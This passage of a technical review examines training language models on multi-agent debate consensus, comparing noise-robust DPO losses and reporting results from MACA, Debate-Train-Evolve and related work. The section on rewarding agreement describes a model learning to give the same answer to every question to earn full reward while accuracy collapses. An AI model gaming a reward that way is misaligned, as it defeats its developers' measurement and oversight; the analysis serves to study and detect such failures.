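The rows come from three teams with different graders and opponents, so only the changes within a row are comparable. Luo and colleagues trained the Qwen model and compared it with the average of three models trained by DPO on clean labels, which is why its row starts at 50. Liu and colleagues trained Pythia 2.8B on the safety data. The other four rows are from Xu and colleagues, who compared each model with its SFT version. They used a small statistical model to give each pair a flip score based on features such as answer length, then flipped the pairs with the highest scores rather than random ones.

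The Qwen results are the clearest evidence on random errors. The win rate falls by about four points for each of the first two steps and by seven for the third. At the initial rate, random errors in roughly one label in six would produce a seven-point drop like the one in the Stanford project. The comparison is loose because the students used a different opponent, but it suggests that label noise would have to be quite common to explain their result. Noise that common is unlikely if their grader also labelled the pairs.

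These results also support the idea that random flips mainly slow learning. After one pass through the data, the model ranked clean pairs about as accurately with 30 per cent of the labels flipped (65.9 per cent) as with no flips (64.7 per cent). But its win rate against the same opponents, which had trained for two passes, was 26.4 per cent with the flips, compared with 37.8 per cent without them. More training made up for some of this loss. With 20 per cent of the labels flipped, two passes gave a win rate of 41.7 per cent, higher than one pass with no flips.

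A single measure can hide the harm. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, as the flip rate rose to 30 per cent, the win rate fell by only 2.4 points, but the share of answers that one safety classifier rated unsafe rose from 57 to 69 per cent.

The flips that Xu and colleagues chose by features had more erratic effects. For Pythia 1B on UltraFeedback, the win rate fell until 20 per cent of the labels were wrong, then rose by more than eight points. With 1,000 test prompts, the random choice of prompts is unlikely to explain so large a rise. The model's accuracy at ranking clean pairs fell at every step, from 68.2 to 51.9 per cent, which is close to guessing. Perhaps the flips taught the model a habit that the grader happened to reward, such as writing answers of a certain length, but the researchers do not investigate this.

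Flipping 10 per cent of the labels in HH_Golden cut the win rate from 87 to 34 per cent, so the trained model wrote worse answers than the model it started from, even though it still ranked 93.5 per cent of the clean pairs correctly. Xu and colleagues explain that DPO is more fragile on this dataset because the chosen and rejected answers come from clearly different distributions. Debate pairs have the same problem when a strong model wrote most of the chosen answers.

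### Repairs inside the loss

The simplest repairs assume that every label has the same probability $\varepsilon$ of being wrong. Conservative DPO (cDPO), which Mitchell proposed in 2023, mixes a little of the opposite label into every pair:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cDPO}} = (1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(m) + \varepsilon\,\ell(-m), \qquad \ell(m) = -\log\sigma(m).$$

Robust DPO (rDPO), by Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, subtracts the opposite label instead and rescales the result:

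$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rDPO}} = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(m) - \varepsilon\,\ell(-m)}{1-2\varepsilon}.$$

The subtraction makes the errors cancel on average. If a share $\varepsilon$ of the labels is wrong, the average of this loss over right and wrong labels equals the DPO loss for the right label. But rDPO also adds $\varepsilon/(1-2\varepsilon)$ to the gradient weight of every pair, which is 0.33 for $\varepsilon = 0.2$, 2 for $\varepsilon = 0.4$, and undefined at 0.5. This added weight stays constant throughout training, so if a model can memorise single pairs, training keeps pushing it to fit the wrong labels more strongly too.

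Other repairs give each pair its own weight $w$, the probability that its label is right, and use the loss

$$-\log\bigl[\,w\,\sigma(m) + (1-w)\,\sigma(-m)\,\bigr].$$

With $w = 1$ this is ordinary DPO, with $w = 0.5$ the pair has no effect, and with $w = 0$ the label is fully reversed. The next table compares the push towards the labelled answer under the four losses at an error rate of 20 per cent ($w = 0.8$).

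| Loss | Margin −4 | Margin −2 | Margin 0 | Margin +2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.12 |
| cDPO | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.30 | −0.08 |
| rDPO | 1.32 | 1.21 | 0.83 | 0.45 |
| Weighted pair | 0.05 | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.09 |

Only the last loss treats strong disagreement between the model and a label as a sign that the label may be wrong. DPO, cDPO and rDPO push the model hardest on the pairs where its ranking differs most from the label.

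The methods differ in how they find $w$. Xu and colleagues' FA-DPO predicts it from features of the pair. In Luo and colleagues' RW-DPO, every weight starts at 1 and stays there unless the model favors the rejected response by a margin that is large compared with the usual spread of margins, in which case the weight falls. In theory it can reach 0, but with the settings used for the language model it stops at 0.54, so RW-DPO almost ignores the pairs whose labels are most suspect and never reverses them.

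*PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) splits each pair between three possibilities: the label is right, the label is reversed, or the answers are tied. The split depends on how the pair's margin compares with a running average. For ties, the loss discourages a large margin in either direction.

A tie option suits the contradictory pairs that arise when two answers are equally good. DPO would learn an arbitrary preference from each such pair. To test this, Cho and colleagues replaced up to 30 per cent of the UltraFeedback pairs with pairs whose answers had equal scores. PLC-DPO beat plain DPO trained on the same data in 58.3 per cent of comparisons when no pairs were replaced and in 68.5 per cent when 30 per cent were replaced.

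Luo and colleagues compared five losses on the Qwen model with randomly flipped preference pairs. For cDPO and rDPO, they used the true flip rate, which a developer would not normally know.

| Loss | No flips | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 50.0 | 45.9 | 41.7 | 34.5 |
| cDPO | – | 43.9 | 36.6 | 29.9 |
| rDPO | – | 49.4 | 46.6 | 40.0 |
| PLC-DPO | 53.8 | 53.7 | 54.2 | 54.0 |
| RW-DPO | 52.8 | 53.4 | 53.7 | 55.1 |

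The poor result for cDPO makes sense given its loss function. Labels with 20 per cent errors already reduce the best margin to 1.39. cDPO weakens the signal further by blending in another 20 per cent of opposite labels, which lowers the effective share for the right answer to 68 per cent and the best margin to 0.75. rDPO restores the average gradient to its clean-label level and recovers part of the lost performance.

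Whether cDPO or rDPO does better depends on the errors, however. When Xu and colleagues flipped 20 per cent of the pairs in UltraFeedback, choosing them by their features, cDPO had a win rate of 66.1 per cent, DPO 56.4 and rDPO 54.9. With 10 per cent of the pairs flipped in HH_Golden, rDPO reached 82.8 per cent and cDPO 57.0.

PLC-DPO and RW-DPO kept their win rates even with 30 per cent of the labels flipped. Cho and colleagues report a similar pattern on 80 questions from the Vicuna test set. PLC-DPO's win rate against DPO trained on clean labels was 65.6 per cent with 10 per cent of labels flipped and 61.9 per cent with 30 per cent flipped. Five rival methods had win rates between 26.9 and 56.9 per cent at the higher flip rate. With so few questions, each win rate has a standard error of more than five percentage points.

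### Whether the repairs find the wrong labels

A stable win rate does not prove that a method has identified the flipped pairs. At a flip rate of 20 per cent, RW-DPO lowered the weight of 31 per cent of the flipped pairs and 11 per cent of the correct ones. Because correct pairs were four times as common, 60 per cent of the pairs whose weight it lowered had the right label. In Luo and colleagues' analysis, the flipped pairs received 20 per cent of PLC-DPO's total correction, which is no better than chance because they made up 20 per cent of the data. PLC-DPO still had an equally high win rate.

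In Cho and colleagues' own test, PLC-DPO gave an average reversal weight of 0.47 to flipped pairs and 0.20 to the rest, which is far better than chance. One possible reason for the conflict is that Luo and colleagues calculated PLC-DPO's weights from the finished model, which had already trained on every label twice and may have learned the wrong ones.

Both methods also beat plain DPO when no labels had been deliberately flipped. UltraFeedback may already contain many doubtful labels, since 22.9 per cent of those that Cho and colleagues checked conflicted with a separate reward model's. But the methods may also improve training for reasons largely unrelated to wrong labels.

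CompassDPO gives more reason to think so. It mixes in the reversed label for a few strongly disputed pairs and limits the influence of the pairs with the highest loss. Liu and colleagues found that its lead over DPO fell from 15.7 points with no flips to 13.3 points with 30 per cent, although the lead should grow with the flip rate if the method worked mainly by undoing flips. In separate tests, limiting the influence of high-loss pairs helped more than mixing in reversed labels.

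There is also a limit on what any method can learn from one label. Luo and colleagues imagine a test in which the true strength of a preference, $d$, is known and a label is as likely to be flipped as not. The best possible guess about whether someone flipped it is then wrong with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{|d|}}.$$

In the Bradley-Terry model, an honest rater chooses the answer with the lower reward with probability $1/(1+e^{|d|})$, where $d$ is the difference in reward between the two answers. This probability is 50 per cent for a tie, 27 per cent for $|d| = 1$ and 12 per cent for $|d| = 2$. A rater who slightly prefers answer A will therefore often choose B, so one vote for B is weak evidence of a flipped label. To identify every flipped label among 20,000 pairs, $|d|$ would have to be about 10 for every pair, so that an honest rater would choose the lower-reward answer only about once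 in 20,000 times.

### Why shared errors in debate defeat these methods

This limit matters most for essays and other matters of taste. A maths problem has a right answer, so the correct label never varies, and anyone who knew the answer could spot a reversed label. But the loss function has no access to the answer. PLC-DPO, RW-DPO and CompassDPO instead use the trained model's own margin, which comes from training on the same labels.

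Suppose a dataset has ten pairs on compound discounts, and the agents' shared mistake has reversed seven of them. After a short period of ordinary DPO, the model favours the mistaken calculation. Its preferences match the seven reversed pairs and conflict with the three correct ones, so the reweighting method lowers the weight of the correct pairs. Luo and colleagues point out that their likelihood stays the same if all the labels and all the weights are swapped. Only the penalty on distrusted labels and the starting point distinguish the two solutions, and both favour trusting the majority of the labels.

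Flipped labels can mislead RW-DPO even when they are a minority of the dataset. Luo and colleagues describe a case where the labels are flipped on exactly the pairs where a wrong rule disagrees with the true one. Nearly all the labels then fit the wrong rule, so plain DPO moves towards it, and RW-DPO ends up close to the same result. Cho and colleagues concede a similar weakness, that the margin can mislead when the trained model and its reference share systematic errors. Such shared errors are normal in methods like MACA, where the agents, the reference and the trained model are all copies of one model.

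Using a single error rate for the whole dataset is no better. MACA's reversal rate averages roughly 28 per cent, but it may be above half on hard problems. Suppose only 40 per cent of the labels on those problems are right. At the start of training, plain DPO moves the model the wrong way with an average push of 0.10. rDPO with $\varepsilon = 0.28$ more than doubles this to 0.23, because it amplifies every label on the assumption that most are right.

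FA-DPO has the best chance of correcting systematic errors, because it looks for features that predict them. With 40 per cent of the labels flipped, it raised Llama 3.1 8B's win rate from 56.1 to 68.5 per cent and Mistral 7B's from 35.4 to 59.0. However, the test suited the method, because Xu and colleagues generated the flips from features such as length, and FA-DPO looked for them with a model of the same type that also used length. It might therefore correct a judge's bias toward long answers. But a misunderstanding about discounts doesn't show up in an answer's length, and catching it requires information from outside the debate.

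### Harm from correctly labelled pairs

Even correctly labelled pairs can harm the model, because the better answer may still be worse than what the model would have written by itself. Cho and colleagues saw signs of this when they trained on HH-RLHF, an older dataset of conversations. Performance eventually fell with every method they tested, which they attribute to training answers of lower quality than the SFT model's own. HH-RLHF also has noisy labels, so the two causes are hard to separate. Still, a debate among weak agents can pair a poor answer with a terrible one, and DPO will move the model towards the poor one.

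Chosen answers from a much stronger model carry the opposite risk. Suppose the model being trained gives its own rejected answer a log-probability of −60 and the stronger model's chosen answer −200. With $\beta = 0.1$, raising the chosen answer's log-probability to −180 produces a margin of 2, and the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.13. But the model is still extremely unlikely to write anything like the chosen answer. Lowering the rejected answer to −80 instead would produce the same margin, but it would teach the model what to avoid and little about what to write.

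That may be why Hao's model did so badly when all the chosen answers came from outside the model, and the Stanford debate pairs may have had the same flaw. None of the repairs above would detect it, because the labels are correct and the model soon ranks the answers the same way.

The chosen answer can even lose probability, as in outcome B of the earlier example. This preference displacement, also known as likelihood displacement, arises because the two answers share the same parameters. Let $g_w$ and $g_l$ be the gradients of the log-probabilities of the chosen and the rejected answer. A small DPO step moves the parameters in the direction $g_w - g_l$, so the two log-probabilities change in proportion to

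$$\text{chosen: } \|g_w\|^2 - g_w \cdot g_l, \qquad \text{rejected: } g_w \cdot g_l - \|g_l\|^2.$$

The product $g_w \cdot g_l$ measures how much a change to one answer's likelihood also changes the other's. If $\|g_w\|^2$ is 4, $\|g_l\|^2$ is 9 and the product is 5, the chosen answer's log-probability changes by −1 and the rejected answer's by −4. Both answers become less likely, but the loss still falls because the margin between them grows. If the answers had nothing in common, the product would be zero and the chosen answer would become more likely.

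Displacement is a risk mainly when the two answers in a pair are similar. Discussion can easily produce such pairs, since agents that have read each other's work may write nearly the same solution and differ in one step. The answers usually overlap less when the chosen one was not written by the model being trained. Those pairs are less prone to displacement, but they make it easier for the model to learn style instead of substance.

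The lost probability must go to other answers. The loss does not control which ones, so they may be better or worse than both answers in the pair. Corrections for noisy labels don't prevent this. They change the size of the step, and sometimes reverse it, but they still move the model along the same line, $g_w - g_l$.

One remedy for displacement is to add the SFT loss on the chosen answer, which rises whenever that answer becomes less likely. But this makes a reversed pair more harmful, because the model also learns to imitate the wrong answer. Developers can detect displacement with little extra computation by recording the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected answers separately during training.

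## Results from training on debate without an outside check

Three research teams trained models on the agents' consensus, without using correct answers or any other check. All three report clear gains on maths problems, even though a majority vote among agents produces many reversed pairs. Much of the gain is real, but some of it comes from models learning to finish their answers within a length limit, and several training runs left the model much worse.

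### Gains on four small models

Samanta and colleagues tested MACA, which ranks majority answers above minority ones, on four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. For each dataset, they ran debates on 1,500 problems, trained the model on the results and tested it on 500 others. They compared SFT on the majority answers with GRPO, DPO and KTO. KTO is a relative of DPO that doesn't need pairs, since it raises the probability of each majority answer and lowers that of each minority answer separately.

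The table gives the percentage of problems that one model solves alone, averaged over three training runs.

| Model and problems | Before | SFT | GRPO | KTO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2B, GSM8K | 23.0 | 24.8 | 34.4 | 45.1 | 43.9 |
| Llama-3B, GSM8K | 57.3 | 56.0 | 52.4 | 65.8 | 65.0 |
| Phi-4B, GSM8K | 67.3 | 69.6 | 67.1 | 75.6 | 76.9 |
| Llama-8B, GSM8K | 57.9 | 42.1 | 62.5 | 72.4 | 77.4 |
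| Qwen-2B, MATH | 7.7 | 11.5 | 18.1 | 20.2 | 23.5 |
| Llama-3B, MATH | 27.9 | 25.9 | 35.2 | 40.6 | 40.7 |
| Phi-4B, MATH | 34.6 | 34.6 | 37.4 | 33.8 | 34.6 |
| Llama-8B, MATH | 22.9 | 23.2 | 29.7 | 39.4 | 46.0 |

DPO improved seven of the eight results and left Phi-4B unchanged on MATH. The trained models also debated better. The consensus of three Llama-8B agents on MATH was right 32.8 per cent of the time before training and 59.7 per cent after DPO.

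SFT did much worse than DPO when both trained on the same debates. On GSM8K, SFT cut Llama-8B's accuracy from 57.93 to 42.09 per cent when the model worked alone, and from 74.00 to 66.27 per cent in debate. DPO raised accuracy to 77.36 per cent alone and 81.93 per cent in debate.

Although SFT imitates the majority answer even when it is wrong, wrong answers can't be the main cause of the drop in accuracy. SFT on responses that matched the known solutions lowered Llama-8B's accuracy when answering alone about as far, to 40.20 per cent.

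Imitating a consensus does not always do harm. Subramaniam and colleagues fine-tuned another Llama model with 8 billion parameters on consensus answers to grade-school problems, and its accuracy when answering alone rose from 75.0 to 81.6 per cent. They used 500 problems and updated all the model's weights, with a very low learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷. MACA trained a small set of added weights on top of a compressed model, with a learning rate of up to 10⁻⁵. Any of these differences might explain the drop, but nobody has tested them.

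### Learning to finish in time

MACA limited each response to 256 tokens to save computation. Before training, Qwen-2B hit this limit on 82.8 per cent of its MATH responses. An unfinished response counts as wrong and is grouped with the minority responses, so training favours responses that reach an answer within the limit. Learning to finish in time is useful, but it is different from learning to solve harder problems.

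Samanta and colleagues repeated some tests with a limit of 2,048 tokens, which no response reached. The training debates still used the short limit.

| Model and problems | Accuracy before and after training, 256 tokens | Accuracy before and after training, 2,048 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2B, MATH | 11.6% → 26.8% | 38.9% → 45.2% |
| Qwen-2B, GSM8K | 25.9% → 52.7% | 48.9% → 71.3% |
| Llama-3B, MathQA | 29.1% → 45.8% | 45.8% → 60.8% |

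On MATH, the longer limit alone raised the untrained Qwen-2B's accuracy by 27.3 points, more than the 15.2 points it gained from training under the short limit. Training added only 6.3 points under the longer limit, which gave the model room to finish its answers. On GSM8K and MathQA, a set of multiple-choice maths problems, most of the gain from training remained under the longer limit.

A limit of 512 tokens was enough to remove some of Llama-3B's gains. Under the short limit, training on all three maths sets raised its score by 21.2 points on MATH and 10.8 points on GSM8K. With 512 tokens, its MATH score rose by 6.4 points and its GSM8K score fell by 0.2 points.

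The researchers estimate that better reasoning accounts for 69 to 100 per cent of the improvement, depending on the test. By this estimate, letting Qwen-2B finish its incomplete responses would not have raised its score on MATH. But in another of their tests, the untrained model's MATH score rose from 10.4 to 32.8 per cent when the limit on response length increased from 256 to 512 tokens, so the estimate must understate the effect of the limit, at least for this model.

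Answer format and length also inflate MACA's most striking result. After training only on maths, Qwen-2B's accuracy on CommonsenseQA rose from 3.8 to 63.4 per cent. The first score is well below the 20 per cent expected from random guessing among the five options, so the model must have known more than that score reflects. Counting right answers in the wrong format as correct reduces the gain from 59.6 to 21.4 points. Some of the remaining gain may come from the trained model finishing more of its answers, since the untrained model ran out of tokens on about three-quarters of the questions.

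### Debate labels against correct labels

Samanta and colleagues also trained each model with labels from known solutions, to see how much errors in the vote harmed training. In their summary of this test, the text attributes the results to Llama-3B, but the table attributes them to Llama-8B. The starting scores match those of Llama-8B.

The full results cover all four models on MATH and GSM8K. With DPO, debate labels did better than correct labels in six of the eight cases, and their average advantage over all eight was 2.3 points. With GRPO, correct labels did better in six of the eight, by an average of 1.7 points. The researchers conclude that debate labels are comparable to correct ones.

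KTO with correct labels cut Llama-3B's accuracy on GSM8K from 57.3 to 27.3 per cent, while KTO with debate labels raised it to 66.3 per cent. More accurate labels should not cause such damage, so something else must have differed between the two runs.

The two kinds of label may produce different training examples. Suppose two agents finish with the same wrong answer and the third runs out of tokens. The vote gives two pairs in which a finished response beats an unfinished one. Known solutions give no pairs, because all three agents failed. Debate labels may therefore teach a model to finish more often. If that explains the close results, they don't show that a vote can replace known solutions. A comparison without the token limit would settle this, but the researchers don't report one.

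*Multiagent Finetuning* also reports results for STaR, a method that repeatedly trains a model on those of its own answers that match the known solutions. STaR did better than a single model trained on consensus answers in seven of nine combinations of model and dataset, and its average over all nine was 2.8 points higher. Some of that advantage may come from STaR's extra rounds of training. The paper instead compares STaR's single model with a group of three generators and three critics that debate their answers, and the group scores higher.

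### Debate labels against a single vote

A developer could also skip the discussion and train on a vote among the agents' first answers. Samanta and colleagues tried this with DPO on four models and two datasets. Training on the debate did better in all eight cases, by 1.4 to 14.4 points.

| Model | MATH, first vote | MATH, debate | GSM8K, first vote | GSM8K, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2B | 11.7% | 26.1% | 42.3% | 50.2% |
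| Llama-3B | 43.6% | 52.7% | 74.4% | 76.5% |
| Phi-4B | 39.9% | 46.7% | 82.3% | 83.7% |
| Llama-8B | 39.7% | 53.1% | 80.7% | 86.0% |

This is the best evidence that discussion itself improves the training data. The comparison still favours debate somewhat, because three agents write six responses per problem in a two-round debate but only three before the first vote. A vote among six independent answers would have been a fairer baseline.

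It is also unclear why debate data worked better. More accurate responses can't explain it for Llama-8B, whose agents were right slightly less often after reading each other's work (56.5 per cent on GSM8K, down from 57.9). The other agents' answers in the training prompts don't explain it either. Models trained without them averaged 51.9 per cent accuracy when working alone, compared with 51.5 per cent for models trained with them, although including them did improve the trained models' accuracy in debate by about one point on average. The remaining possible explanations are a better division into majority and minority answers, and some quality of the second-round responses other than correctness, such as completeness.

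### The best of six training runs

In *Debate, Train, Evolve*, the researchers instead run the debates first and store each consensus answer, then train one model with GRPO. A new response earns 2 points if it matches the stored answer, 0.5 for the right format and up to 0.5 for being short. They tested six models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters.

The next table shows how many points a three-agent debate added to the original model's accuracy, and how many points the trained model gained when it answered alone.

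| Model | GSM-Plus, debate | GSM-Plus, trained | GSM8K, debate | GSM8K, trained | ARC-Challenge, debate | ARC-Challenge, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | +11.3 | +13.9 | +9.6 | +10.3 | −0.7 | −0.9 |
| Qwen 3B | +6.3 | +7.8 | +1.1 | +2.0 | +1.1 | +0.4 |
| Qwen 7B | +5.6 | +6.1 | +0.5 | −2.4 | +4.4 | +3.7 |
| Qwen 14B | +5.5 | +7.1 | +0.5 | +0.9 | +3.5 | +2.9 |
| Llama 3B | +5.5 | +8.1 | +1.3 | +2.5 | +3.1 | +4.1 |
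| Llama 8B | +5.2 | +10.6 | +0.5 | +5.1 | +7.4 | +8.9 |

In most cases, training improved the single model's accuracy roughly as much as debate had improved the group's, and often more. Where debate lowered accuracy, as it did for the smallest model on ARC-Challenge, training lowered it too. The main exception is Qwen 7B on GSM8K, where debate helped slightly but training cut the model's accuracy from 90.67 to 88.32 per cent. After reading the training data, the researchers attributed this drop to shortcuts that hurt the model on easier questions.

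These figures are too optimistic because the table mostly reports the run with the highest test score. The researchers trained each model six times per dataset, with two sampling temperatures and three training lengths. On GSM8K, only 17 of the 36 runs beat the original model. All six runs of Qwen 7B did worse than the original, so its reported loss is the smallest of the six. Five of the six runs of Qwen 14B also lost accuracy.

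The results on GSM-Plus are more robust, since 32 of the 36 runs improved on the original model. The average gain over all runs is 4.9 points, compared with the 8.9 points the paper reports. Two of the reported scores, 69.50 per cent for Qwen 3B and 78.88 per cent for Qwen 14B, are higher than any of the six runs in the detailed results.

The test questions for GSM-Plus were probably also in the training data. GSM-Plus contains eight variations of each of the 1,319 test questions in GSM8K, for a total of 10,552, which is exactly the number of questions in the training pool. The 2,400 test questions would then be a subset of that pool. Training did not use the solutions, but it would have used the questions. This could help explain why the gains on GSM-Plus were much steadier than those on GSM8K.

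Some evidence suggests that what the models learned applies beyond the training questions. After training on GSM8K, five of the six models improved on CommonsenseQA, by 1.1 to 3.4 points, but the smallest model lost 2.2 points.

### SFT, DPO and GRPO on the same questions

The researchers behind *Debate, Train, Evolve* compared three training methods on GSM-Plus, each with 10,000 training steps.

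| Model | Original | SFT | DPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | 42.00% | 47.31% | 51.34% | 55.92% |
| Qwen 3B | 61.75% | 58.33% | 64.32% | 69.50% |
| Qwen 7B | 68.62% | 67.89% | 69.88% | 74.71% |

The text mentions accuracy losses on the 3B model with both SFT and DPO, but the table shows a loss only with SFT and a 2.6-point gain with DPO.

GRPO ranks above DPO here, whereas in MACA DPO beat GRPO in 10 of 12 cases. GRPO's lead may not hold, because its scores are the same selected results as before. For Qwen 1.5B, the run at the other temperature, with the same number of steps, ended at 19.00 per cent. The two projects also used different length limits and rewards, so their results don't show which method is better in general. In both projects, SFT is usually the weakest of the three.

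SFT only trains the model to copy majority answers, which it could often have written anyway, whereas DPO and GRPO also lower the probability of answers that disagree with the consensus. In MACA's training, the probability of rejected answers fell sharply, while that of chosen answers stayed about the same or rose slightly. The model therefore seems to learn mostly to write fewer answers that disagree with the majority.

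The methods also differ in how much they change the model. The researchers measured this with the KL divergence, which is zero if two models give every answer the same probability and grows as their probabilities diverge. GRPO, whose loss included a penalty on this divergence, stayed below 0.24, while DPO averaged 0.43. The researchers believe that smaller changes protect skills the model already has, but three models and three methods are too few to separate this effect from the effects of other differences.

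More data also helped. Qwen 3B scored 69.50 per cent when trained on all 10,552 questions. Training on a random 2,000 gave 58.10 per cent, which is lower than its score without training, and training on only the questions that agents had debated gave 62.70 per cent. Including the questions on which all agents agreed immediately therefore raised the score, although those questions add nothing to MACA's preference pairs. They may have helped only because they made the dataset larger.

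### A second round of training

If training on debate improves the agents, they could debate again and produce better data for another round. In practice, most of the improvement comes in the first round.

Samanta and colleagues trained four models for three rounds on each of two datasets. The average accuracy of a single model rose from 37.3 to 51.0 per cent in the first round, then to 51.4 in the second and 51.8 in the third. The gains may have slowed partly because trained agents disagree less and so produce fewer preference pairs. After one round, 43.4 per cent of the debates among Qwen-2B agents on GSM8K were unanimous, up from 13.4 per cent before training.

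In *Debate, Train, Evolve*, a second round of training often made models worse. The smallest Qwen model scored 2.8 points lower on GSM-Plus after the second round than after the first. The researchers link this to the sampling temperature, because the model's KL divergence between rounds was 0.37 at a temperature of 1.0 and 0.11 at zero. They recommend lowering the temperature for small models in later rounds.

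Stopping training early protected the model more than lowering the temperature, which is not a reliable remedy. After 5,000 steps of second-round training, Llama 3B's score on GSM-Plus fell to 23.02 per cent at a temperature of 0.8 and 25.08 per cent at 0.2. At 0.2, the score was still 52.42 per cent after 2,000 steps.

The second round of training also weakened later debates. On GSM-Plus, a group of Qwen 7B models reached up to 77.75 per cent after one round, but at best 70.50 per cent after two, below the untrained group's 74.17 per cent. Qwen 3B showed the same pattern, with 70.29 per cent after one round, 64.47 per cent after two and 68.00 per cent untrained. The researchers describe these debates as relatively stable, which is true on GSM8K but not on GSM-Plus. Repeated training on debate can therefore weaken the debates that supply its better answers.

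When Subramaniam and colleagues trained a single model, it declined after the first round. They avoided this problem by training several models. They trained three generators, each on its own first answers that matched the consensus, and three critics, on debates in which an agent either kept the consensus answer or switched to it from a different one.

A group of Phi-3 models scored 58.8 per cent on MATH problems of low and medium difficulty after one round and 66.0 per cent after five. A group of Mistral models improved from 22.5 to 28.2 per cent. Several measures of diversity held steady or rose in these groups but fell in the single model.

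Raising the single model's sampling temperature to 2 did not produce the same improvement, so random variation does not replace models that have learned different approaches. But the scores of 58.8 and 66.0 per cent are for the whole group, which needs six trained models to answer a question. The researchers suggest training one model on the group's debates to avoid running all six, but they did not test whether it would keep the gains of all five rounds.

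One round had a smaller effect on a single Phi-3 model. Its accuracy without debate rose from 45.6 to 50.2 per cent, about 1.5 standard errors.

### Collapse when agreement is the reward

All these projects store the consensus answer before training. A developer can instead take a new vote at every training step, using the answers the model gives at that step. This removes the need for separate debates, but it lets the model earn the reward without solving anything.

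Let $p(a \mid x)$ be the probability that the model gives answer $a$ to question $x$. With many samples, the vote almost always picks the most probable answer, so the average reward on the question is

$$R(x) = \max_a\, p(a \mid x).$$

The reward reaches its maximum of 1 when the model always gives the same answer to a question, right or wrong. Training on this reward can raise accuracy at first. Suppose a model solves 58 per cent of problems on a single try, but its most common answer over repeated tries is right on 74 per cent. If training strengthens the most common answer to each question, accuracy rises to 74 per cent. On the other 26 per cent, the model becomes more certain of a wrong answer.

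The larger danger is that the model can learn to give the same answer to every question, because the same parameters produce all its answers. A model that always answers 0 is perfectly consistent and receives a reward of 1 each time, while an honest model whose most common answer makes up 80 per cent of its samples receives only 0.8. The only part of the objective that favours the honest model is a penalty on drifting from the reference model.

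Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) observed this kind of failure in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*. When they rewarded a model for matching its own majority vote, its maths at first improved about as much as it did with rewards for correct answers. With longer training, performance suddenly collapsed, as the model learned to give consistent answers that had little to do with the question.

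Stored answers remove this shortcut within a round, because a constant answer of 0 earns a reward only if the stored answer is 0. They don't guarantee stable training. In *Debate, Train, Evolve*, one run of Llama 8B ended at 0.15 per cent on GSM8K (2 correct answers out of 1,319). After half as many steps at the same temperature, the score had been 84.91 per cent. Two runs of Llama 3B ended at about 3 per cent. Unstable optimisation is a more likely cause than the shortcut, since a constant answer would have earned almost no consensus reward.

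If a model loses its ability to match stored answers, its reward drops, so the developer can notice the failure and return to an earlier copy. If the model's current votes set the reward instead, agreement and reward both look excellent during the collapse, and only a check against something outside the model would reveal it.

In MACA, using GRPO to train Llama-3B on the vote among first answers cut its accuracy on GSM8K from 72.8 to 50.5 per cent. Wrong labels may not explain all of this loss, because GRPO with correct labels also lowered the model's accuracy in a separate comparison, from 57.3 to 54.9 per cent. Some of the harm may come from how GRPO worked with this model and its token limit.

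### Why wrong votes can still train well

A model can learn from a vote that is wrong on a quarter of the questions, possibly because even a wrong vote gives many answers the correct reward.

Suppose the right answer is 36 and a model gives eight answers: 42, 42, 42, 36, 51, 17, 9 and 80. The vote picks 42, so it wrongly rewards three answers and denies 36 a reward, but correctly gives the other four nothing. If the model had instead answered 42, 42, 63, 75, 51, 17, 9 and 80, the vote would still pick 42, wrongly rewarding two answers and correctly giving the other six nothing. Scoring this second set against the known solution would give all eight answers zero, and the model would learn nothing from them under GRPO.

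This only limits the damage, because training still moves the model towards 42. Wrong votes do little harm overall only if their effects also cancel out across questions. As with reversed pairs, this can happen when the errors are unrelated, but not when most of them come from one misunderstanding.

The results fit this explanation. On GSM-Plus, all six trained models in *Debate, Train, Evolve* outscored the debates among the original models, by an average of 2.4 points. In MACA, the trained Llama-8B solved 77.4 per cent of GSM8K problems alone, compared with 74.0 per cent for the original model's debates. A model that only copied its labels, errors included, could not have outscored the debates. MACA's gain, however, may come from better use of the token limit.

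None of the teams reports whether its trained models became more confident in shared mistakes. Average accuracy can rise while accuracy on a minority of topics falls. Testing the trained models on the questions that the original agents unanimously got wrong would show whether this happens.

### Starting accuracy, model size and type of question

A model that starts with low accuracy can still improve. Qwen-2B's score on MATH rose from 7.7 to 23.5 per cent, although its low starting score partly reflects unfinished responses. The results in *Debate, Train, Evolve* suggest that whether debate is more accurate than a single agent is a more useful guide to improvement than starting accuracy. A developer can measure this before training with a few hundred solved problems, even if the training data has no solutions.

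Samanta and colleagues argue that a model needs some basic ability before it can learn from its own consensus. This is surely right in the extreme case, since agents that never find a right answer can't prefer one, but their evidence is weak. They point to Qwen-2B, which solved none of 40 competition problems under the 256-token limit, before or after training. The model had trained only on other, easier datasets, so the test doesn't show what happens when a model trains on consensus about problems that are too hard for it. With 512 tokens it went from two correct answers to five, but those numbers are too small to mean much.

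There is little evidence about large models. The largest open model in the three projects has 14 billion parameters, and its gain on GSM-Plus was 7.1 points in the main results but at most 4.1 points in the detailed ones. Subramaniam and colleagues also trained GPT-3.5, whose size OpenAI has not published. After one round of training, its accuracy without debate went from 46.8 to 48.9 per cent on MATH and from 75.6 to 75.0 per cent on grade-school problems, both within the margin of error. A strong model has less to gain on easy problems because its agents already agree on the right answers. It might gain more on problems at the limit of its ability, but these experiments did not test large models on such problems.

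All three projects used questions with a short final answer, so a program could count the votes without a judge. Their gains on maths therefore give little reason to expect gains on the open-ended prompts of the Stanford project, where the win rate fell to 46 per cent. They do show that a model does not always get worse when agents label their own training data.

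## Checking debate outputs before training on them

A model can improve by training on its own agents' consensus, but if most of the agents share a mistake, neither the consensus nor a loss designed for noisy labels corrects it. A verifier adds information from outside the debate. How much this helps depends on how many of the debate's answers were right and how often the verifier accepts right answers and wrong ones.

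### How a filter changes the data

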